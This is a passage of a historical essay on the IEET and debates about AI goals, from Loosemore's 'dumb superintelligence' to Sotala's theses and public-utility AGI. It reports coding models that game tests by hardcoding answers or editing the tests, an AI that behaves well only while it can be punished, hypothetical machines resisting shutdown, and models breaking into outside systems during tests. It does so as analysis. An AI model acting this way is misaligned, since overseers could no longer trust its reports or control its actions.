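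They thought governments were unlikely to ban AGI, since no clear test separates it from ordinary AI and any country that stopped would expect others to carry on. They were also more doubtful about the nanny than Goertzel had been five months earlier. They wrote that it was unclear whether a nanny would be easier to build than an AGI that improved itself unpredictably. One team might therefore be building a nanny while another rushed towards a Singularity with a copy of the same code. In 2011 Goertzel had compared the nanny only with a safe superintelligence, although the comparison with an unsafe one matters more for a plan meant to win a race.

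Goertzel's later work has followed the open approach more than the AI nanny proposal. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, a decentralised network for AI programs, and he has since argued for AGI that no single company or government controls.

### Loosemore and the dumb superintelligence

Goertzel and Muehlhauser disagreed about which safe machine to build, but both assumed that a badly specified one could be disastrous. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, thought the best-known stories about such disasters made no sense. He took the prospect of powerful AI seriously, and had written a paper with Goertzel arguing that an "intelligence explosion" was probable.

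The institute published Loosemore's "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence" in 2012, shortly after the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the New Yorker that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore replied that a machine able to outwit the whole human race could not be stupid enough to think it was making people happy while they all begged it to stop. He later explained that the machine would have to understand human intentions extremely well to defeat every attempt to unplug it, and he saw no reason why that ability should fail on the instruction to maximise pleasure. Some readers had taken him to mean that an AI too dim to understand friendliness would be too dim to do harm.

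*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) extended the argument to other scenarios, including Yudkowsky's tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky had used that scenario to criticise a proposal by Bill Hibbard, who answered in 2006 that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a molecular smiley face from a human one. Loosemore added that programmers could include "checking code" to compare the AI's plans with what they said they had intended. Yudkowsky had liked that idea but warned that the AI might satisfy the check by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore asked why the AI would rewire the programmers before asking them if its instructions were to ask first.

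Loosemore blamed the scenarios on their inventors' assumption that an AI would be designed to reason with logical statements towards explicitly written goals, and to follow what he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Such a machine cannot consider that its own reasoning may be wrong, even when it meets strong evidence that a conclusion is unsound. It may attach a probability to the conclusion, but it does not let the context overrule it. Yet any intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. It would know it was fallible but have to act as if it were not. Loosemore believed that no superintelligence could tolerate this contradiction, and that it would redesign itself to remove the doctrine.

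Loosemore thought the AI would turn itself into a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many small units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single sentence about happiness could then determine everything the machine did. He argued that human minds work in roughly this way, so about seven billion examples already existed, while nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind. The abstract of the 2014 paper predicts that a badly designed AI would "make itself safe". *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version, is more careful and says only that it would become "(probably) safer".

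### Understanding and wanting

Rob Bensinger, who later worked for Yudkowsky's institute, gave the main reply in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its makers had meant, perhaps better than they did, but argued that it might not want to do it. A machine can have an accurate understanding of human values without having them as goals.

Bensinger argues that programmers must give an AI its first goals while it is still too simple to understand human values, which the programmers themselves cannot fully describe. By the time the AI understands those values, it is already pursuing the goals it was given, and learning that those goals were a mistake gives it no reason to change them. Telling it at the start to "do what we mean" does not solve the problem, because someone must still turn that instruction into something the early AI will act on correctly.

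Readers who commented on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* made similar points. One denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed in the doctrine of infallibility. This reader said the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario would listen to the protests and understand them, but carry on because its goals didn't require it to stop. Another suggested that the real issue was infallible *goals*, since a machine may doubt any of its beliefs about the world and still have no way to conclude that its goal is wrong. A third compared the AI to a computer with a hard-wired fault in its arithmetic, which would use the same faulty arithmetic to check its sums.

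A reader who worked on numerical optimisation gave the real example of the mathematician George Dantzig, who once had a computer design the best possible weight-loss diet. The program solved the problem he had written down, but its diet called for 500 gallons of vinegar. His wife, Anne, could laugh at the recipe, but people will not always have time to inspect a plan before a machine carries it out. Another reader observed that some of the seven billion people cited as examples of safe design are murderers.

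Loosemore protested that Bensinger had answered a claim he never made. In the stories Loosemore was attacking, the AI sincerely tries to make people happy. He regarded checking with them as part of that goal, so the AI would want to check as much as it wanted anything else. These stories often did feature a well-meaning machine that misunderstands, so his criticism of them is fair. But he assumed that the programmers had already given the AI the goal they intended, which Bensinger thought very difficult. Bensinger was right on the central point, because an AI can understand a wish without sharing it. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise lists as separate questions whether a superintelligent AI would want to follow instructions and whether it would read them too literally.

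### Sotala's three theses

Kaj Sotala had defended the Singularity Institute's position for years, including after it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. A long argument in a Facebook group persuaded him that Loosemore had a point. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), published on the IEET's site that November, Sotala explained how much of the old position he still held.

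He illustrated Loosemore's point with a programmer who trains an AI on harder and harder requests. The AI puts a red block on a green one, turns off the lights and writes a sonnet. When the programmer asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, it answers that the line would not scan. Each request requires it to work out what the programmer means. An AI that took "make people happy" to mean dopamine drips would be ignoring so much context that it should have failed long before, when it might have written a sonnet after being asked to move the blocks.

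Sotala agreed that many standard thought experiments were misleading in this way. He still found them useful for people who think Asimov's laws of robotics, or a simple rule about happiness, would be enough. AI researchers already know that concepts are complicated and depend on context, so the fact that happiness is complicated does not show that values pose a *special* problem.

He traced the confusion to a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which argues that human values are complex and hard to specify. In Sotala's view, it ran together two claims:

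- **The Indifference Thesis:** an AI can be dangerous without being hostile, simply because it does not care about some of the things people care about.
- **The Difficulty Thesis:** getting an AI to care about human values in the right way is so hard that people may fail even if they take strong precautions and design its goals with great care.

Sotala thought most people would accept the Indifference Thesis, since builders pave over ants without any ill will toward them. He judged that Muehlhauser and Helm had defended it reasonably well but had not supported the Difficulty Thesis. He argued that their literal-minded machine would have failed its early tests, and that nobody can directly install an English sentence as an AI's goal.

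Sotala no longer endorsed the Difficulty Thesis in that form. It had rested on the belief that human values cannot be reduced to a few rules and that losing even one of them could be catastrophic. He still thought values were complex, but researchers had found that a program trained on a simple language task, such as judging whether sentences are valid, also learns a good deal about the world. Complicated human concepts might therefore be easier to learn than he had supposed. He defended only a Weak Difficulty Thesis, which holds that human values are harder to learn and internalise correctly than most other concepts, so an otherwise intelligent AI might end up with different values and act against ours.

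Sotala offered three possible reasons for this. One is that people may learn values partly through empathy, which an AI might lack. He described an acquaintance with strong psychopathic traits who had believed until quite late in life that crying was a tactic for winning sympathy, yet was socially successful and even charismatic. Another is that human values may depend on human needs. Many people resist animal rights because they enjoy meat, but an AI does not eat and might reach quite different conclusions.

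His other reason, social enforcement, matters most to the dispute with Loosemore. Many people may behave decently only because others hold them to account. An AI could similarly learn that behaving well is to its advantage while it is weak, and stop once nobody could punish it. Such an AI would pass the test with the blocks and the sonnet perfectly, because passing would serve its purposes. The test therefore cannot show what an AI would do with power, even though it can show that the AI understands people.

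Sotala still supported AI safety research but had become much less gloomy about it. MIRI's writings, including his own, had seemed to imply that humanity would very probably fail even if all its best minds worked on the problem. He now thought that if *some* of them took it seriously and were cautious, they would "probably be able to crack it".

### What current models have shown

Loosemore was largely right about understanding. By 2026, chatbots routinely interpret instructions in context, and a chatbot asked to cheer somebody up does not propose a dopamine drip. They are neural networks, which makes them closer to his swarm relaxation systems than to the logical machines he criticised. They learn from enormous amounts of text and have picked up human concepts in the process, much as Sotala thought possible.

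Loosemore also expected such a system to act on what its makers had meant, but this expectation has held up less well. When asked for a program that passes a set of tests, coding models sometimes write code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem, or change the tests themselves.

The models probably didn't misunderstand the request, because they interpret much subtler ones correctly. Bensinger's distinction explains their behavior better. Training rewards a model for passing tests, and it can learn to pursue that even when the programmer wanted something else. People can still catch these models cheating, so they differ from the AI Sotala described, which behaves well until nobody can punish it. But their cheating supports his Weak Difficulty Thesis, because they have learned what people mean more reliably than they have learned to act on it.

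## Cutbacks, university partnerships and renewed activity (2016–2026)

A year after Sotala's essay appeared, Hughes proposed that the institute stop treating AI risk as one of its main subjects. In a letter that the IEET published on 3 November 2016, he told supporters it was time for "a major change of course". One reason was that he thought the five programmes had spread a small budget so thinly that the institute "did everything a little less well". The programmes also made it hard to raise more money, because donors could not tell what they would be paying for.

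The other reason was that specialists now did much of the work better. Hughes credited Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with putting AI risk on the international agenda and helping to start dozens of projects, including the Future of Life Institute. Seth Baum, one of the IEET's own scholars, ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The gap was widest in technical research, because the IEET published arguments about AI but did no technical work. According to the *FHI Annual Review 2016*, FHI research associate Jan Leike and two researchers from MIRI presented a solution that year to a long-standing open problem in game theory.

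Hughes was right not to compete there, though specialist bodies can close too. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, while the IEET is still operating.

Hughes wanted the institute to concentrate instead on building a worldwide technoprogressive current in politics, universities and futurist circles. In the institute's 2013 reader survey, only anti-ageing work was more popular than this goal. The first project would be a policy briefing book like those of the Brookings Institution and the Heritage Foundation. Each entry would describe an issue in a couple of paragraphs, outline the main technoprogressive ideas for dealing with it and list further reading. Hughes expected the sharper politics to put off some affiliates and invited them to tell him if it did.

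Donald Trump won the presidency five days later. On 11 November Hughes argued that left-wing opponents of technology had offered people an uninspiring future, while libertarian futurists had reinforced the suspicion that progress would benefit only the rich. He thought a technoprogressive programme could address both problems.

### Did the institute decline?

The institute had little income for years before Hughes wrote his 2016 letter, and its income began to rise in 2020. ProPublica's *Institute For Ethics And Emerging Technologies Inc*, a page on which the American news organisation collects the institute's tax filings, gives an income below $50,000 for 2008 and for every year from 2011 to 2019, with no figures for 2009 and 2010. These finances do not fit the common view that the institute faded, for which the letter is the best evidence.

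| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $46,685 | $36,496 | $27,012 |
| 2012–2019 | under $50,000 a year | not reported | not reported |
| 2020 | $100,117 | $713 | $101,244 |
| 2021 | $237,523 | $25,530 | $313,237 |
| 2022 | $423,317 | $154,894 | $524,114 |
| 2023 | $31,819 | $132,486 | $421,387 |
| 2024 | $614,974 | $186,476 | $1,053,759 |
| 2025 | $103,496 | $198,352 | $899,978 |

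Most of the new money came from a bequest by one supporter, Klaus Otten. IEET's *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022) put the expected bequest at about $1.1 million and small donations over the previous two years at $800. In 2023 the institute received $16 in contributions. Its finances had recovered, but it had not solved the fundraising problem that Hughes described in 2016. If it kept spending at the 2025 rate and received nothing more, its assets would last about four and a half years.

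The institute's output of popular writing fell. It published "thousands" of essays on its website until 2019, at least two a week on average, and then moved to the blogging platform Medium. The 2022 report highlights seven recent essays there, three of them by Hughes. The institute has since added newsletters and podcasts, but there is no evidence that they match the old volume.

Academic output held up better. The institute's progress reports list six open-access articles for each year from 2022 to 2024, although one, on the ethics of having children aboard spaceships that travel for generations, appears on both the 2023 and 2024 lists. Steven Umbrello, the managing director, wrote or co-wrote all six articles on the 2024 list, which shows how much the institute's scholarship depended on him.

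The number of paid staff also fell. Treder had once been full-time managing director, but Umbrello never earned much more than $30,000 a year from the institute, and Hughes drew no salary. Cause IQ's *Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET)*, an entry in a database of American charities, lists no employees in 2023, though this excludes the university researchers the institute was by then helping to fund.

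### Fellowships in Boston and Turin

Hughes is an associate provost at the University of Massachusetts Boston, according to a biographical note in the journal Orbis Idearum. The institute's main partner is the university's Applied Ethics Center. The two organizations funded Alec Stubbs, their first postdoctoral fellow, for two years of work on automation and the future of employment. Stubbs was particularly interested in how workers and users might govern digital platforms democratically.

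In 2016 Hughes said it no longer made sense for the institute to focus on technological unemployment. Otten's bequest probably helped bring the subject back. The trust restricted the money to the ethics and policy of AI and human enhancement, so the institute could spend it more easily on automation research than on a general political movement.

The partners held a conference on work in November 2023. IEET's *2023 Progress Report & 2024 Plans* (2023) also records two joint white papers, one on higher education and the other on making virtual-reality platforms safe for citizens, workers and consumers. A third, on chatbots as therapists, followed in 2024.

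That year they hired Cody Turner to study AI and human cognition. According to the IEET's *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024), his questions included whether an electronic device can be part of its user's mind, and how brain implants affect autonomy and personal identity. The Boston partners scheduled a conference on brain-computer interfaces for June 2026. In its announcement of the conference (2026), the IEET asked whether several brains could share one consciousness.

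Umbrello ran the work on human enhancement at the University of Turin, where the institute funded a fellow, Cristiano Calì, and set up a research centre. The centre planned to train its members in Z-Inspection, a procedure for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy. A team works through realistic scenarios of the system in use and looks for ethical conflicts. Z-Inspection is closer to practical AI safety than most of the institute's earlier publications, but it is used to assess particular products and is not designed for a machine that resists human control.

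By 2022 the institute had also renamed its journal the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, dropping the earlier title's reference to evolution. Walker was once again the editor.

### The TESCREAL dispute

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attacked a group of movements they called "TESCREAL". The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope that humanity will spread through space), rationalism, effective altruism (the attempt to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future has great moral weight). Gebru and Torres argued that these movements share people, money and ideals, and together drive the race to build AGI.

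Torres later described TESCREAL as a name for "the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview" and its intellectual history. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) adds that most people who hold this worldview want posthumans to replace our species, perhaps very soon. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) also compares these aims with eugenics, contrasting twentieth-century eugenicists' focus on particular groups within the human species with Thiel's hope of transforming people's minds and whole bodies.

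Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied for the institute on 12 June 2023 with "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (title as given in *James J. Hughes CV*). They objected that the critique treats philosophies with incompatible principles as a single movement, and defended a left-wing tradition of thinking about the future.

"Conspiracy theory" is too strong, because a critic can trace a shared history without alleging a plot. That history is real, and the institute is part of it through Bostrom, at whose Oxford centre much longtermist work began. But Hughes and Sennesh were right that a common history does not produce common politics. Hughes had spent years arguing with libertarian transhumanists and Singularitarians, and he wanted to tax and regulate the industry that Torres was criticising.

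Torres had once been an ally. In the 2016 letter, Hughes named Torres among the writers whom the institute had promoted and helped to launch their own projects. The two still agree on a good deal. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent, and Hughes shares this complaint.

Their remaining disagreement is about enhancement. Torres counts people as favouring human extinction even if they want posthumans to be transformed versions of ourselves. Hughes thinks the line between human and posthuman is arbitrary, so people who gradually change themselves have not died out. The case against his view is stronger if enhancement becomes hard to refuse. A person who must accept an implant to keep a job has not chosen freely. The institute itself asks how to protect the right *not*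 to use such technology in a competitive society.

### Politics again, and autonomous weapons

The political project of 2016 sped up after the American election of November 2024, when Hughes began to draft a policy agenda with Eli Zupnick, a political consultant. IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism* called for strong redistribution, for treating new technologies as an urgent political issue, and for large public projects that would restore people's faith in government.

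Hughes now produces the Technoprogressive Hub, a podcast and newsletter that the institute sponsors. In the spring of 2026, he and Matteo Rossi MacDermant discussed the policies of sympathetic politicians, such as the California congressman Ro Khanna, in their weekly conversation there. MacDermant has his own institute-sponsored outlet, Bread and Robots. In *Anti-Social Labor and The Fight for Technoprogressive Futures*, published there in November, MacDermant (2026) argued that technology embodies the labour of society as a whole, and that its owners take their power from that labour.

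On 19 and 20 September 2026 the institute and London Futurists, a discussion group, held a free conference in London. London Futurists' *The Technoprogressive Opportunity* asked how a technoprogressive coalition could grow strong enough to counter rival worldviews. Hughes (2026), in *IEET News*, reported that 140 people came, with opinions on everything "from the Singularity to the minimum wage". That is a good turnout for an organisation without full-time staff, but very small for a movement that hopes to change governments. The organisers are considering a second conference in Scotland in 2027.

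The briefing book has also returned, as a handbook on fifty policy topics. Hughes and MacDermant have set the chapters at about 3,000 words each, or some 150,000 words in all. In October 2026 they had an outline and were looking for contributors. The 2016 version, with a few paragraphs and a reading list for each issue, would have been far easier to finish and is still the better plan for an institute of this size. Hughes had blamed the institute's earlier troubles on attempting too much.

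The work with UMass Boston has produced results faster. The partners have begun a two-year project on autonomous military technology, for which the institute funded two doctoral candidates, a postdoctoral researcher and William Casebeer, an Air Force lieutenant colonel and career intelligence analyst. The project's first white paper, *Compelled to Automate*, by the doctoral student Alan Zebek, examines lessons from the war in Ukraine about giving machines a role in finding and attacking targets, and draws on the papal encyclical on AI.

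The institute continued to write about AI risk rather than leaving it to specialists. Umbrello contributed an article on AI alignment to the journal's issue for the second half of 2026. The article's title, "Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment", refers to the objection that aligning AI is not enough.

### AGI as a public utility

The new agenda's main AI proposal is to make AGI a public utility. A utility, such as a water company, may be publicly or privately owned, but the state requires it to serve everyone on fair terms and limits its prices. The agenda Hughes drafted after the 2024 election proposed experimenting with both public ownership and utility regulation for the most powerful models, in addition to rules like the European Union's.

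Language models learned from the work of billions of people, so he thinks those people deserve a say in how the models operate and a share of the profits. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, his address to the London conference, Hughes (2026) extends this argument to scientific knowledge in general, which he calls the product of centuries of collective labour. He also sets out a four-layer "Technoprogressive Stack" of policies, with computing infrastructure at the bottom and individual self-determination at the top. In a talk that spring, he had proposed "universal basic compute", which would guarantee everyone access to AI.

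In the same talk Hughes defended government by algorithm, arguing that algorithms are easier to fix than biased human institutions, but he insisted that people must govern the algorithms. He had earlier compared CEV to despotism because voters could not correct such a machine. The two positions are consistent as long as voters can overrule the software in practice.

The utility plan deals well with profits and access but has less to offer on control. That problem became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, as the company described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In "Technoprogressives and Rogue AI", Hughes and MacDermant connected such break-outs with the case for a public utility. Public ownership could remove some of the commercial pressure to release a model early, but it would not by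 itself make the model obey, and governments can race one another just as companies do.

A government may also be a bad owner of AGI. Hughes believes that fascism is gaining ground in the United States, and he lists state capitalism with mass surveillance among the futures he wants to avoid. Nationalising AGI would give such a state the power he fears. His plan therefore depends on first winning the political struggle, or on a form of public ownership that a hostile government could not easily capture.

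State ownership raises a further difficulty if the machine turns out to be conscious, because under the institute's own principles it would then be a person, and a state cannot own a person.

### An immigration policy for machine minds

Hughes discussed machine persons in October 2026. He began with the philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose book *Humanity's End* (2010) had criticised Hughes, Kurzweil, Bostrom and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey. Agar argued that our values depend on the kind of beings we are, so we have no reason to want abilities that would turn us into something else. He expected radically enhanced people to see their interests as separate from ours, and thought that even if they were kind, we would live under a power we could not understand.

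In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) still rejects this as an argument against human enhancement but accepts it as an argument against superintelligent machines. He argues that people enhance themselves gradually, through medical systems that democracies can regulate. A woman with a neural prosthesis for dementia still votes, pays taxes and is somebody's daughter. He writes that superintelligent machines are arriving all at once, "aligned with profit and opaque even to ...".

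He therefore calls for "a conservative immigration policy for machines", under which the democratic state would decide whether and how self-willed AI comes into existence. If machine minds with real interests arrive, the state should examine their values and behaviour and extend their legal status as they earn trust. They could eventually gain personhood, but the state should not grant it in advance to whatever AI companies sell.

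Much of this was already in his 2007 talk. He still thinks that a machine could be a person, that most possible machine minds would be deeply alien, and that enhanced humans are safer to live alongside. But in 2007 he thought a machine qualified for citizenship if it could understand and obey a citizen's obligations, and he now thinks it must also show over time that it can be trusted. He had also expected AI to emerge unplanned, but in 2026 a handful of known companies are building it, so a government can realistically try to decide beforehand.

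His moral argument has also changed. He still argues that personhood does not depend on species, but he now adds that morality should centre on the forms of consciousness that create it, and that human consciousness is the only such form we know of. This brings him closer to Agar than his title suggests. If values depend on who holds them, a machine could make the same argument for putting machines first.

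Hughes also describes billionaires as the hostile posthumans already among us, with Elon Musk as his chief example. Their surveillance, political influence and control of information give them superhuman powers, and he thinks they see their interests as separate from everyone else's. This weakens his contrast between people and machines, because billionaires have ordinary human brains and grew up in human families, yet by his account that has not kept them loyal to the rest of us. Unchecked power seems to be the greater danger, and it would be just as dangerous in an enhanced human.

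The comparison with immigration also has limits. Unlike a migrant, who has human rights whether or not a country admits them, a machine mind exists because somebody built it, and it may have nowhere else to go. If it could suffer, it would need some protection from its owners while the state was still deciding whether to trust it. Hughes's gradual extension of legal status could provide this if protection from cruelty came long before the right to vote.

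Trust would be hard to establish. Sotala had pointed out that an AI might behave well only while others could punish it, and a machine that wanted citizenship would have a strong reason to behave well during its probation. A cautious state could therefore grant rights that add little to a machine's power, such as protection from abuse, much sooner than the rights to own property and vote.
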